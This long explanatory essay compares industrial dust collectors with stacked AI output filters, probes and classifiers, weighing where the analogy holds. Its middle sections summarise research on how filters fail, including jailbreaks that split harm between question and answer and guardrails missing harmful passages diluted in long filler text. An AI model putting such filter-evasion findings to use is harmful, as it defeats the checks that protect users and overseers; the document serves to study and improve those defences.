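# What industrial dust collectors predict about filtering AI outputs, and where the comparison fails

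## How dust collectors and AI output filters work, and how to test a comparison between them

A dust collector removes solid particles from industrial exhaust gas before the gas reaches the open air. Coal boilers, cement works, foundries and grain mills all use them. Many plants use two kinds in a row. A cyclone first spins the coarse particles out of the gas, and then a baghouse, a large housing full of fabric filters, catches most of the rest. Companies that run AI chatbots similarly place output filters between the language model that generates the text and the user. These filters are automatic checks that can stop an answer before or while it reaches the user. Some developers also run these checks in sequence, starting with one that uses little computation and following it with one that uses more.

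Engineers have been measuring dust collectors since before the Second World War, and they know in some detail what gets past them and why. AI output filters are only a few years old. If stacks of dust collectors and stacks of output filters work alike in the respects that matter, research on dust collectors can help predict how output filters will behave, for example when a second filter is worth adding. If they do not, the comparison will mislead people, and the mistake will be hard to notice because diagrams of the two stacks look alike.

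### From the inlet to the stack

A fan, usually downstream of the collectors, pulls gas from a hood over the dusty process through ductwork and into the cyclone, an upright metal cylinder that narrows to a cone at the bottom and has no moving parts. In the most common design, the duct joins the cylinder near the top and at a tangent, so the gas enters along the wall and begins to spin. *APTI 413*, a US Environmental Protection Agency training manual, gives the normal entry speed as 20 to 50 feet per second (about 6 to 15 metres per second), which produces between half a turn and three turns inside the body. The gas spirals down along the wall, reverses near the bottom, climbs the middle in a tighter spiral and leaves through a tube in the roof. The tube extends some way down into the cylinder to keep gas from flowing straight across from inlet to outlet.

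Particles have more inertia than the gas around them, so they drift outward as the gas curves, while drag pulls them back along with the flow. According to EPA's *Air Pollution Control Technology Fact Sheet* on cyclones, inertia exceeds drag for large particles, which reach the wall, but not for small ones, which leave with the gas. Engineers describe a given cyclone by its cut diameter, the particle size that it captures with 50% efficiency. The captured dust slides into a hopper and leaves through a valve at the bottom. The valve must seal well because a cyclone upstream of the fan runs below atmospheric pressure, so a leak draws in air that lifts dust out of the hopper and carries it towards the outlet.

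Single cyclones range from about one foot to more than twelve feet across. Narrow ones separate dust better, because a tighter turn produces a larger centrifugal force, but each handles little gas. To get both good separation and a large flow, plants combine from 16 to several hundred small cyclone tubes side by side in one unit. The EPA classes cyclones as "precleaners" and judges that they generally cannot meet strict pollution rules alone. They usually serve as an inexpensive way to remove most of the dust before the gas reaches a finer collector.

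The baghouse is the finer collector. EPA's *Air Pollution Control Technology Fact Sheet* on fabric filters describes the pulse-jet design, in which long cloth bags hang in rows inside a housing. Each bag is closed at the bottom and open at the top, and an internal cage holds its shape. Gas passes inward through the cloth, rises out of the open top and goes on to the stack. The dust stays on the outer surface in a layer called the dust cake, which can itself trap more particles. At intervals, a burst of compressed air lasting at most a tenth of a second travels down the inside of a bag and flexes the fabric, and the dust drops into a hopper. Cleaning goes row by row, so the other bags keep filtering.

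The bags in a baghouse may be 6 to 9 metres long, and the baghouse for a 250-megawatt power-station boiler may hold 5,000 of them, with a total cloth area of about 46,500 square metres. New units are designed to capture 99 to 99.9% of the dust, while older ones in service capture 95 to 99.9%.

### Four quantities

Those percentages refer to *collection efficiency*, the share of incoming dust that a collector captures, by mass unless stated otherwise. *Penetration* is the share that gets through. With m_in for the mass of dust that enters and m_out for the mass that leaves with the gas:

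efficiency = (m_in − m_out) / m_in

penetration = m_out / m_in = 1 − efficiency

A baghouse that takes in 1,000 kilograms of dust and emits 10 has an efficiency of 99% and a penetration of 1%. At 99.9% efficiency, it would emit 1 kilogram. The two efficiencies look almost the same, but the emissions differ by a factor of ten, so penetration is often the more useful number. Measuring by mass also gives great weight to large particles, because one sphere 100 micrometres (millionths of a metre) across has the volume of a million spheres 1 micrometre across.

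Particle size needs a definition of its own. Dust comes as spheres, fibres and irregular clumps, and a width read off a microscope slide is a poor guide to how a particle will move in air. Engineers use the *aerodynamic diameter*, the diameter of a sphere of unit density (one gram per cubic centimetre, the density of water) that settles in air as fast as the particle does. For particles larger than about 0.5 micrometres, EPA gives the approximation

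aerodynamic diameter = d × √(ρ × C)

where d is the physical diameter in micrometres, ρ is the density in grams per cubic centimetre, and C is a correction that allows for the gaps between gas molecules. The correction matters mainly below about 3 micrometres. A quartz sphere 10 micrometres across, with a density of 2.65, has an aerodynamic diameter of about 16 micrometres. "Size" below always has this meaning.

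The last quantity is *pressure drop*, the pressure that gas loses in crossing a collector. American engineers state it in inches of water, the height of a water column that the pressure difference would hold up. One of EPA's estimates for a cyclone is

pressure drop = K × gas density × (inlet velocity)²

with K a constant for the design, so doubling the inlet speed quadruples the loss. The manual works through a high-efficiency cyclone with air entering at 50 feet per second and gets 4.5 inches. Baghouses typically run at 4 to 6 inches. The fan must make up the loss, and the power this takes, before any waste in the fan and motor, is the pressure drop multiplied by the volume of gas per second. Five inches of water (about 1,245 pascals) across a flow of 50 cubic metres per second comes to roughly 62 kilowatts, day and night.

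### The filters around a language model

Developers train their models to decline harmful requests. The training sometimes fails, and some users try to make it fail with a *jailbreak*, a technique for getting past a model's safeguards. Filters add a second line of defence. BlueDot Impact, an organisation that teaches AI safety courses, points out that filters operate during deployment, when somebody asks a question, whereas most other methods act during training.

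Most filters are classifiers, which are programs, often small language models, that score how likely a piece of text is to be harmful. An *input classifier* scores the user's request, an *output classifier* scores the model's answer, and an *exchange classifier* scores the answer together with the conversation that produced it. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, replaced separate input and output classifiers with an exchange classifier after testers found ways to hide harm so that it showed only when the question and answer were read together. For example, an answer about "food flavorings" looks harmless without the request that made the phrase a code for chemical reagents.

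A *probe* works without reading the text at all. At each step of generating an answer, a language model computes long lists of numbers, its activations. A linear probe multiplies each of these numbers by a weight fixed in training and adds up the results:

score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ + b

Here the a's are activations, the w's are weights and b is a constant. The model computes the activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. Anthropic argues that probes are also harder to fool, since an attacker can manipulate a model's wording more easily than its internal state. But in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), the technical paper on the same system, the best probe alone only approached the robustness of classifiers built from separate models.

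The filter acts on items that score above a *threshold* chosen by the developer. Any threshold produces two kinds of error. The *miss rate* is the share of harmful items that score too low and get through, and the *false-alarm rate* is the share of harmless items that score too high and are wrongly blocked or flagged. Lowering the threshold reduces the miss rate but raises the false-alarm rate. A miss rate means little without the false-alarm rate, because a filter that blocked everything would miss nothing. *Constitutional Classifiers++* deals with this by setting every system to refuse 0.1% of the exchanges in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, before comparing how many attacks succeed.

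In Anthropic's test of its first generation of classifiers, 86% of jailbreak attempts succeeded without the classifiers and 4.4% succeeded with them. The 4.4% describes the whole system, including any attempts the model itself declined. The figure to compare with a dust collector's penetration is 4.4 divided by 86, or about 5%, which is the share of otherwise successful attacks that still got through. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the classifiers increased computation by 23.7% and refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations. The refusal figure is rough because it amounts to only about 19 conversations.

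The developer sets a filter's threshold and separately decides what the filter does with exchanges that score above it. The filter can *block* the answer and give the user a refusal, or *escalate* the exchange to a slower, more accurate check that then decides. Escalating a harmless exchange uses extra computation but doesn't by itself deny the user an answer, so an escalating filter can flag far more exchanges than a blocking one. Anthropic's newer system is an *escalation cascade*, in which a probe screens all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a combination of probe and classifier. Over a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, it refused 0.05% of harmless queries. Anthropic puts the added computation at roughly 1% for another model, Claude Opus 4.0.

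In a factory, all the gas that leaves the cyclone passes through the baghouse, but a cascade of AI filters sends only flagged exchanges to its second stage. A harmful answer that the first stage doesn't flag therefore goes straight to the user.

### When a likeness supports a prediction

The psychologist Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, describes an analogy as one system of relations that holds across different sets of things, whether or not the things resemble each other. By that standard, a paragraph can be compared to a speck of fly ash if the relations match. Testing the comparison means finding out which relations do.

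The philosopher Mary Hesse's *Models and Analogies in Science* (1966) gives a method for tracking where two systems match and where they differ. It lists the features of the familiar system, the source, in one column and those of the less familiar system, the target, in a second column beside it. Reading across the columns shows similarities and differences. Reading down a column shows how the features of one system relate to each other, usually as cause and effect. Shared features form the positive analogy, features that differ form the negative analogy, and features nobody has yet been able to place form the neutral analogy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* illustrates this by comparing gas molecules to billiard balls. Both have mass (positive), only the balls have colour (negative), and whether both have the same cross-section when they collide was at first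 an open question (neutral).

An analogy is useful in research because of its open questions, whose answers may reveal similarities or differences. Niels Bohr's model of the atom fitted hydrogen, but the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts that its neutral features turned out to be negative for atoms with more than one electron. Some differences between dust and text are clear without an experiment. For example, a person whose request fails can reword it, while a particle stopped by a filter does not change shape and come back.

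A long list of shared features is weak evidence by itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* repeats an example from the philosopher Peter Achinstein. The relation "has the same colour as" among swans has the same logical properties as "is congruent with" among line segments. Each holds between a thing and itself, works in both directions and passes along a chain. Swans of the same colour tend to gather in groups, but one should not infer that congruent line segments do, because the shared properties have nothing to do with why swans gather. Hesse therefore required that the relations between the source's features be causal, and that there be no compelling reason to deny that the same kind of causal relation holds in the target. One may then expect the effect in the target if the cause is present there.

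A cyclone lets fine dust through because drag on a small particle exceeds its outward inertia. The same is true in a second cyclone of the same design, so it helps least with the dust that the first one missed. By analogy, a second classifier much like the first should miss many of the same harmful answers. Supporting this prediction requires evidence that some property of the answers causes both classifiers to fail on them; it isn't enough that cyclones and classifiers are both filters. Researchers can look for such evidence by running both classifiers on one set of harmful answers and comparing the *joint miss rate*, the share that every filter lets through, with the rate that unrelated errors would produce.

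The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds the causal condition too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve features that lightning shared with electricity in the laboratory and conjectured that lightning, too, would be drawn to metal points. He was right, although he knew of no causal link between those features and attraction to metal points. But Franklin ended the passage with "Let the experiment be made", which seems about right, since such a list can make a test worth running but is a poor basis for relying on the answer beforehand.

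John Norton, in *The Material Theory of Induction*, holds that a causal connection is not enough to make an analogy reliable. Living underwater has a real causal connection with having gills, yet whales have none. Physicists once concluded that heat was a conserved substance because it passes from hot regions to cold ones much as a fluid spreads. In the nineteenth century, James Joule and others showed that heat and work convert into each other. In Norton's view, no general form of argument separates good analogies from bad ones, and each inference needs an established fact about the target to warrant it. A known cause in dust collectors is therefore a reason to look for the same cause in output filters, but we have to measure actual filters to find out whether it is there.

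### Proposed counterparts

The table pairs the main terms. Each pairing is a hypothesis, and the third column lists what would have to be true for it to support predictions.

| Dust collection | Output filtering | Hypothesis to test |
|---|---|---|
| Particle | Output: an answer or part of one | Hypothesis: harm comes in separate items that a filter can catch one at a time |
| Small size | High difficulty: how likely filters in general are to miss a given harmful item | Hypothesis: the items that one filter misses are those that other filters tend to miss |
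| Clean gas | Useful text | Hypothesis: filtering removes the harmful part of the stream and leaves the rest intact |
| Penetration | Miss rate | Hypothesis: a rate measured on one set of harmful items holds for another set of similar difficulty |
| Pressure drop | Cost: computation, delay and wrongly refused requests | Hypothesis: catching more costs more, and a cheap first stage reduces the bill |

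Most of the predictions depend on the second row, which is also the least secure. Engineers can measure the size of a particle without using the collector they want to test. The usual instrument, a cascade impactor, draws a sample of gas through a stack of plates with smaller and smaller holes. The gas speeds up at each plate, so smaller particles hit the surface behind it and stick. Engineers weigh what each surface has caught to get the distribution of sizes. No such instrument exists for measuring the difficulty of text. If "difficult" only means "often missed", then the statement that filters miss difficult items is true by definition and predicts nothing. A fair test would estimate difficulty with one group of filters and use that estimate to predict what a filter outside the group misses. If the prediction failed, difficulty would depend on the filter as well as the item, and nothing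 in the text column would correspond to size.

The comparison in the third row already partly fails, because a baghouse never mistakes air for dust, so a false alarm has no counterpart in the first column. Text filters routinely flag harmless text. At a false-alarm rate of 0.05%, a million harmless queries lead to 500 refusals. The last row counts those refusals as a drawback of filtering, which strains the comparison with pressure drop, a single quantity that the fan must overcome. A text filter has several kinds of drawbacks, and a developer can trade one for another. For example, a second check on flagged exchanges uses more computation but spares some users a refusal.

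## Why a cyclone misses fine particles, and what a single catch rate hides

A cyclone catches a particle only if the particle reaches the wall before the gas carries it out. How fast it drifts toward the wall depends mostly on its size.

### From drift speed to cut diameter

Richards (2000), in *Control of Particulate Matter Emissions*, the EPA's APTI 413 manual, derives the drift speed from two forces. The centrifugal force on a particle of mass m that circles with the gas at speed u and radius R is mu²/R. The mass of a sphere is its density ρ times its volume, πd³/6, so

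centrifugal force = π d³ ρ u² / (6R)

Drag acts in the opposite direction. For particles smaller than about 100 micrometres, Stokes's law gives

drag = 3π μ d v / C

where μ is the viscosity of the gas, v is the speed at which the particle moves outward through it, and C is the correction for the gaps between gas molecules. Drag rises with v, so the particle speeds up only until the forces balance. Setting them equal gives the drift speed:

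v = d² ρ C u² / (18 μ R)

Halving the diameter therefore cuts the drift speed to a quarter, and a 50-micrometre particle drifts about a hundred times as fast as a 5-micrometre one of the same density. The product d²ρC is also the square of the aerodynamic diameter, which makes that definition of size convenient for cyclones.

The cut diameter follows with a little more work. Suppose the gas makes n turns at speed u, which takes a time of 2πRn/u. Multiplying this by the drift speed gives the distance a particle moves outward, and R drops out. If particles enter evenly across an inlet of width B, half of them start within B/2 of the wall, so the cyclone catches half of the particles of any size that drifts exactly B/2. Solving for that size, and leaving out C because it is close to 1 for particles this large, gives the formula of the engineer Lapple:

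cut diameter = √[ 9 μ B / (2π n u (ρ − ρ_gas)) ]

The gas density ρ_gas makes almost no difference in practice. By this reasoning, every particle larger than about 1.4 times the cut diameter should reach the wall. Real cyclones separate less sharply because turbulence keeps mixing the gas. Engineers therefore use Lapple's formula for the 50% point and read the other efficiencies from a curve fitted to measurements.

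Richards works through an example with grain dust of density 80 pounds per cubic foot, about 1.3 times that of water. Air enters at 50 feet per second through an inlet one foot wide and makes one turn. The cut diameter is 20 micrometres. If the flow drops and the air enters at 30 feet per second, the cut diameter rises to 25.8 micrometres, and the cyclone catches less dust of every size.

| Particle diameter (micrometres) | Caught at 50 feet per second | Caught at 30 feet per second |
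|---|---|---|
| 8 | 9% | 0% |
| 12 | 28% | 18% |
| 20 | 50% | 38% |
| 30 | 67% | 54% |
| 50 | 85% | 78% |
| 100 | 98% | 96% |

Each column lists the values of a *size-efficiency curve*. The diameters are physical, and the aerodynamic diameters would be about 13% larger. The exercise assumes an inlet as wide as the cyclone's body, which no working cyclone would have. With an inlet a quarter as wide, the formula gives a cut diameter of 10 micrometres.

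Richards calls the method very approximate because it relies on particle measurements from the 1940s and 1950s. Engineers rarely use it to estimate a real plant's emissions, partly because they seldom know the particle sizes in the incoming dust. They usually measure the emissions instead.

### What the overall figure leaves out

Regulators sort airborne dust, or particulate matter (PM), by size. PM10 means particles with an aerodynamic diameter of 10 micrometres or less, and PM2.5 means those of 2.5 micrometres or less, which can travel deep into the lungs. EPA gives these ranges for the share of each that single cyclones catch:

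| Type of cyclone | All particulate matter | PM10 | PM2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 70–90% | 30–90% | 0–40% |
| High-efficiency | 80–99% | 60–95% | 20–70% |
| High-throughput | 80–99% | 10–40% | 0–10% |

A conventional cyclone can remove 90% of the dust by mass but very little of the dust that does most harm to the lungs. High-efficiency and high-throughput cyclones have the same range of overall catch rates in the first column, so a buyer who saw only that figure couldn't tell them apart. For PM2.5, the highest catch rate for high-throughput cyclones is half the lowest rate for high-efficiency ones.

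A simple dust shows how this happens. Suppose that 60% of its mass is in particles of 50 micrometres, 30% in particles of 20 and 10% in particles of 8, and that it enters Richards's cyclone at the higher speed. The cyclone catches

(0.60 × 85%) + (0.30 × 50%) + (0.10 × 9%) = 66.9%

Of every 100 kilograms of dust entering the cyclone, 33.1 escape: 9 kilograms of the coarsest particles, 15 of the middle size and 9.1 of the finest. The finest particles are 10% of the dust going in but about 27% of the escaping dust, which is what a second cyclone would receive.

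With the proportions swapped, so that 10% of the mass is at 50 micrometres and 60% at 8, the same cyclone running at the same speed catches 28.9%. The catch rate also depends on whether it is measured by mass or by number of particles. In the original dust, the 8-micrometre particles are only a tenth of the mass but about 82% of the particles, so the cyclone catches 66.9% by mass but only about 17% by number.

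Tests on real equipment show the same effect. Sierpien, McDuffee and colleagues (1998), in *Lab Test of MIPS Turbodyne II Precleaner with Scavenge Blower Motor*, measured a device that uses inertia to remove dust from the intake air of diesel engines in US Army vehicles. It caught 98.15% of a coarse test dust and 95.12% of a fine one. Penetration to the engine side was therefore 1.85% for the coarse dust and 4.88% for the fine dust, more than two and a half times as high. The cut size also moved between about 3 and 6.5 micrometres as the airflow and dust concentration changed, so even a full size-efficiency curve holds only for stated operating conditions.

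EPA's *Monitoring by Control Technique* accordingly describes a cyclone's efficiency as directly related to the sizes of the particles in the gas. In general,

overall efficiency = sum over sizes of (share of the dust at that size × efficiency at that size)

An engineer can combine the cyclone's curve of catch rate by particle size with the particle sizes in a particular plant's dust to get a usable estimate of how much the cyclone will catch. The overall catch rate isn't enough for this, because many different combinations of curve and dust would produce the same figure.

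### One filter on several corpora

The same arithmetic applies to any text filter. If a filter misses 5% of one kind of harmful output and 50% of another, testers can get any overall miss rate between those figures by changing how much of each kind they include. The comparison with dust also predicts, though this could turn out false, that miss rates in practice will differ so much between kinds of output that an overall rate means little without the mix tested.

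Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tests a filter for AI agents, which are language models that act by sending commands to other software. The filter checks each command before it runs. It contains no language model, only 174 rules, each a pattern that matches certain strings of text. Yang ran these rules on three collections of labelled actions and counted a miss whenever they let a dangerous action go ahead, with or without a warning.

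The rules missed 6.2% of the 129 dangerous actions in the project's internal benchmark, 6.1% of the 344 in a corpus that Yang calls independent, and 52.9% of the 87 in one that Yang calls external. The pooled miss rate is 13.4%, which depends on how many cases each corpus contained. If half of an agent's dangerous actions were like those in the independent corpus and half were like those in the external one, the same rules would miss 29.5%.

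The low figures overstate how well the rules work, because the developers had tuned them on the internal benchmark. Yang (2026) explains in *AgentTrust*, an earlier report on the same software, that the project team wrote the independent corpus's 630 cases after freezing the rules. When a case then exposed a missing rule, the team added the rule and kept the case in the test. The 6.1% is therefore a miss rate after patching, and it doesn't measure how the unpatched rules would do on new cases of the same kind. Patching probably explains little of the gap between the corpora, though. Yang later compared the frozen and patched rules alongside language-model judges, and traced the difference between the two sets of rules on the independent corpus to a single dangerous action.

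The rules' coverage matters much more. The default rules missed half the dangers in the external corpus, which deals with cloud accounts, databases, software build systems and the supply of code packages. The rules weren't written for those areas. Doubtful labels are an unlikely explanation for the misses, because the dangers were fairly clear-cut. A person outside the project relabelled all the cases without seeing the original labels, and Yang kept only cases on which the labels agreed.

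Every cyclone catches less of a finer dust, so the external corpus would be like a finer dust only if every filter missed more of it. Another filter's results on the same cases count against this. Yang also tested a judge, a language model from DeepSeek that reads each action and gives a verdict. It missed 10.5% of the dangerous actions in the independent corpus and 5 of the 87 (5.7%) in the external one. Five misses are too few to show that the external corpus was easier for the judge, but it clearly wasn't almost nine times as hard, as it was for the rules.

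A corpus from another research team looks more like fine dust. On 558 risky pieces of code from a benchmark called RedCode-Exec, the rules failed to stop 431, or 77%, and three language-model judges failed to stop 60% to 73%. Yang counted sending an action to a human reviewer as a failure. A collection can therefore be hard for only one kind of filter or for very different kinds.

### Looking for a counterpart to size

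Researchers have no instrument for measuring the difficulty of text, so they usually infer it from what filters or models did with the text.

The most developed method comes from the statistics of examinations. Item response theory estimates the ability of the candidates and the difficulty of the questions together, from the pattern of right and wrong answers. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, treated 192 language models as the candidates and the 5,255 prompts of eight safety benchmarks as the questions. They modelled the probability that a model responds safely as

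P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the prompt's difficulty, and a is how sharply the prompt separates able models from less able ones. When θ equals b, the probability is one half, much as a cyclone catches half of the particles at its cut diameter. A high b, in the words of *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026), means that "even relatively safe models tend to respond unsafely". These are measurements of models answering prompts, so they bear on output filters only indirectly.

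Some of the results support a common scale. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues estimated the prompts' difficulties from three quarters of the models and used them to choose short tests for the rest. These tests predicted the remaining models' full benchmark scores better than random selections of prompts did, which suggests that the difficulty estimates carry over to other models. But a single scale explained only 47% of the variation in the models' abilities across the benchmarks, while three scales, which the researchers call refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, explained 77%. A separate scale for truthfulness is unsurprising, but even the benchmarks of harmful requests didn't all fall on the same scale.

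The sharpness a also varied roughly tenfold from prompt to prompt within every benchmark. When two prompts differ in sharpness, their curves cross, so one is harder for weak models and the other is harder for strong models. Such prompts have no fixed order of difficulty, unlike two particles in a cyclone, where the one with the smaller aerodynamic diameter always drifts more slowly.

Perhaps some visible property of the text could stand in for particle size. Length is the easiest to measure, since counting words requires no filter. In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) placed harmful passages in harmless Wikipedia text and tested 15 filter models, often called guardrails. On average, the guardrails caught 76% of the harmful items at 256 words and 25% at 32,768 words, while their accuracy on harmless items barely changed. All 15 did worse at the greater length. When they instead reached that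 length by repeating the harmful passage, the catch rate fell only from 85% to 68%.

Most of the decline therefore comes from dilution. The guardrails caught about 84% of harmful answers when the harmful passage made up at least half of the words, but 34% when it made up less than 0.5%. *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input* (2025) likewise found that language models got worse at picking out the harmful sentences as mixed texts grew longer.

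Chen and colleagues also found a likely cause, which Hesse's standard for analogies requires. A language model gives each part of its input a weight, called attention, when it computes what comes next. In six guardrails they examined closely, attention on the harmful passage at the moment of the verdict fell to between a third and a fifth of its earlier level as the filler grew. Removing the filler raised the catch rate from 48% to 70%. Keeping an equally short stretch of filler instead of the harmful passage lowered it to 24%, so shortening the text alone was not enough.

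The harmful share of an answer's words is a good candidate for the counterpart of particle size, but the comparison has limits. Chen and colleagues knew which words were harmful because they had inserted them. In an ordinary answer, someone must first decide which words are harmful, and the harm may not come from any single passage. Dilution also doesn't explain every miss, since the guardrails missed about a sixth of harmful answers even when the harmful passage filled at least half of the text. And a developer can raise the harmful share by cutting a long answer into pieces and checking each one, which makes the harmful piece easier to catch, whereas breaking up a particle makes it harder to catch.

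Rarity is another possibility, because filters may do badly on material their developers seldom included. The external corpus fits this idea, as does the weaker performance of many filters outside English. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) separates the general difficulty of a language from the hardness of a particular prompt and from the extra gap between languages, but it estimates all three from whether models responded safely. Researchers could instead count how often a kind of text appears in some public collection. But rarity matters relative to what a filter's developers trained it on or wrote rules for, and that differs between filters. A particle, by contrast, has the same aerodynamic diameter whichever cyclone it enters. Familiarity doesn't guarantee success either. *Harm or Humor* (2026), a benchmark of harmful jokes, reports that a model specialised in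 Arabic did much worse in Arabic than in English.

One advantage of sorting harm by subtlety is that people can label it as explicit or implicit without running a filter. Implicit harm is often harder to detect. On the Arabic jokes, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 85.6% for explicit harm and 71.9% for implicit harm. In *Do You Feel Comfortable?* (2025), classifiers built to find openly toxic language performed poorly on conversations that were harmful without toxic wording. But the gap varies with the filter. Google's Gemini models showed only a marginal gap in English, and GAUGE, a detector designed for hidden harm in conversations, did better than the toxicity classifiers on the same conversations.

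The dependence on the filter is clearest for pattern-matching rules. Yang's second *AgentTrust* report (2026) distinguishes actions that contain a telltale string, such as a command to wipe a disk, from actions that look the same as harmless ones. Uploading data, for example, can be routine monitoring or theft, depending on where the data goes. Yang added rules for cloud and build systems and tested them on the external corpus. Overall accuracy rose from 48% to 56%, but it stayed at 29% on database cases, 59% on monitoring cases and 50% on supply-chain cases. Strong language-model judges scored between 78% and 100% on categories of this kind. Yang concludes that no set of rules could separate such cases. That seems a little too strong, since the destination often appears in the command and a rule could check it against a list of approved addresses. Still, switching to a different kind of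 filter greatly improved accuracy in these categories, where adding rules had not helped.

Difficulty scores have the same dependence. In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang scored each action by how many other filters missed it, then tested whether these scores explained why pairs of language-model judges shared more misses than expected by chance. Scores from the remaining judges explained 54% of the excess. Adding the rule layer to the scoring panel reduced this to 32%, because the rules' misses carried little information about which actions are hard for judges.

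Size has a similar limit in dust collection. Aerodynamic diameter ranks particles well for cyclones because all cyclones depend on inertia and drag. Richards notes that some collectors get slightly better at catching particles below about 0.3 micrometres, because collisions with gas molecules push them about, so the smallest particles are not always the hardest to catch. If text has a counterpart to size, it will probably rank texts well for filters that judge in similar ways, such as language-model judges, but fail when the comparison includes a filter that works differently.

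## How fabric filters catch fine dust, and how they leak

The gaps between the yarns of a woven filter bag can be more than 50 micrometres wide, yet a baghouse captures nearly all particles a twentieth of that size. Most of the particles the cloth stops could fit through the gaps, but they touch something on the way and stick, so the cloth doesn't work mainly as a sieve.

### Why the finest particles are not the hardest

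Three mechanisms bring a particle into contact with a fibre. In *impaction*, the gas bends around the fibre and the particle's inertia carries it straight on, much as inertia carries dust to the wall of a cyclone. Richards shows that this depends on the quantity

d² ρ C v / (μ D)

where v is the particle's speed relative to the fibre, D is the diameter of the fibre, and the other symbols have the same meaning as for the cyclone. In *interception*, the particle follows the gas but passes so close to the fibre that its edge touches, which also happens more often to large particles. In *diffusion*, collisions with gas molecules push a very small particle about at random until it happens to hit a fibre. How fast it wanders depends on

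diffusivity = k T C / (3π μ d)

where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. Here the diameter is in the denominator, so smaller particles wander faster.

A rough sketch of the sum treats impaction and interception together as growing with the square of the diameter, and diffusion as shrinking in proportion to it:

chance of capture by one fibre ≈ a d² + b / d

This is lowest where d³ = b / 2a. If the low point is at 0.3 micrometres, a particle of 0.1 micrometres is about twice as likely to hit a given fibre as one of 0.3, and a particle of 1 micrometre is about four times as likely. Faster gas strengthens impaction and leaves less time for diffusion, so it moves the low point towards smaller sizes. In practice the hardest size to catch is between 0.1 and 1 micrometre, and Richards puts it at 0.1 to 0.5 for collectors in general.

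Unlike cyclones, baghouses can catch fine dust about as well as coarse. *Baghouses and Filters* (Turner, McKenna and colleagues, 1998), a chapter of EPA's cost manual, cites tests on two power-station boilers in which baghouses caught 99.8% of 10-micrometre particles and 99.6 to 99.9% of 2.5-micrometre particles. A conventional cyclone catches at most 40% of PM2.5. The particles that are hardest to catch are much smaller than 2.5 micrometres, so these tests don't show how well baghouses catch them. Richards describes the drop in efficiency at that size as minimal for fabric filters, because several capture mechanisms act at once and the gas passes a great many fibres and dust particles on its way through.

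Smaller particles are therefore harder for a cyclone to catch, but this isn't always true of a fabric filter, which catches a particle of 0.05 micrometres more easily than one of 0.3 micrometres.

### The dust cake and the cleaning cycle

The dust a bag captures becomes part of the filter. Particles lodge on the yarns, bridge the openings and build up a layer whose narrow, winding pores trap the particles that follow. EPA credits this layer, called the dust cake, rather than the fabric, with capturing particles of about a micrometre or smaller. A new bag lets more dust through until a cake forms.

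The cake also resists the gas. If the gas carries a concentration c of dust and passes through the cloth at speed v, then after a time t each unit of cloth area holds an amount of dust equal to c × v × t. The resistance grows with that amount, and the pressure drop is the resistance multiplied by the speed:

pressure drop across the cake = K × c × v² × t

with K a constant that depends on the dust. The pressure drop climbs steadily until the bags need cleaning, generally at 5 to 6 inches of water, then falls and starts to climb again.

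Cleaning leaves patches of cloth with only a thin residue of dust. Richards estimates that the dust cake takes several seconds to a minute to cover these patches. Until then, the bag can let through a lot of dust, especially small particles. Cleaning too hard or too often therefore raises emissions. In a pulse-jet unit that keeps running while it cleans, most of the dislodged dust lands back on the same bag or its neighbours. Turner and colleagues point out that this keeps dust out of the hopper but quickly rebuilds the cake.

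Some fabrics depend on the dust cake more than others. Woven bags, which plants usually clean by shaking or by gently reversing the air flow, depend on it heavily. Pulse-jet units generally use felt, a thick mat of fibres lying in all directions, which can catch many particles even when clean. EPA's *Fabric Filter Pulse-Jet Cleaned Type* says that these units do not rely on a cake, since each pulse removes nearly all of it, and that woven bags in the same units leak badly after cleaning. Richards disagrees about felt, saying that the cake does most of the filtering there too. Turner and colleagues treat the difference as one of degree, because a felt bag left uncleaned for long enough also filters through its cake. Felt seems to manage without a cake much better than woven cloth does, though it still benefits from one.

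### Why the outlet stays nearly constant

EPA calls fabric filters "constant outlet devices" because, for a given filter and dust, the concentration leaving the baghouse stays nearly the same when the concentration entering it changes. Efficiency therefore rises with the incoming dust load, even though the air leaving the stack is no cleaner. A baghouse that emits 0.01 grams per cubic metre is 99% efficient when 1 gram per cubic metre enters and 99.95% efficient when 20 grams enter, and both loads are within the usual range.

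The cleaning cycle explains this. At any moment, cleaning has just removed the dust cake from some part of the filter, and the gas pushes loosened particles through that part. A heavier dust load also closes the bare patches sooner. If ten times as much dust arrives and the patches close in a tenth of the time, about the same amount gets through after each cleaning.

A text filter with fixed settings has no equivalent. It judges each exchange separately, so the number of misses should grow in proportion to the number of harmful items. At a miss rate of 5%, it lets through 5 of 100 harmful answers and 50 of 1,000 answers of the same kind. A baghouse's emissions barely change when dust surges, so the comparison would be falsely reassuring about a surge in attacks, which should cause a proportional increase in leaks from an unchanged filter.

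### Leaks and uncovered traffic

The figures for a baghouse assume that all the gas goes through cloth. If a share s of it finds another way out, and the cloth has penetration p, then

total penetration = s + (1 − s) × p

If 0.5% of the gas bypasses a filter that catches 99.9% of the dust, total penetration is 0.005 + 0.995 × 0.001, or about 0.6%, which is six times the design value. Better cloth would hardly help, since even perfect cloth would leave total penetration at 0.5%.

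Very little damage can produce such a leak. Richards calculates that a round hole one inch across, at a pressure drop of 5 inches of water, lets through 36.6 cubic feet of gas per minute. In another of the manual's exercises, a baghouse with 300 bags handles 23,550 cubic feet per minute. Three such holes would let about 0.47% of that gas through unfiltered, though they would take up only about 3.5 millionths of the cloth's area.

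Gas takes the easiest path, and a hole offers almost no resistance. Grit rushing through it can also wear the hole wider.

Many baghouses have a bypass duct that carries gas around the bags during start-up, when cool, damp gas could ruin them. A damper closes the duct during normal operation, but the full pressure drop across the baghouse acts on it, so even a slight gap lets dirty gas through.

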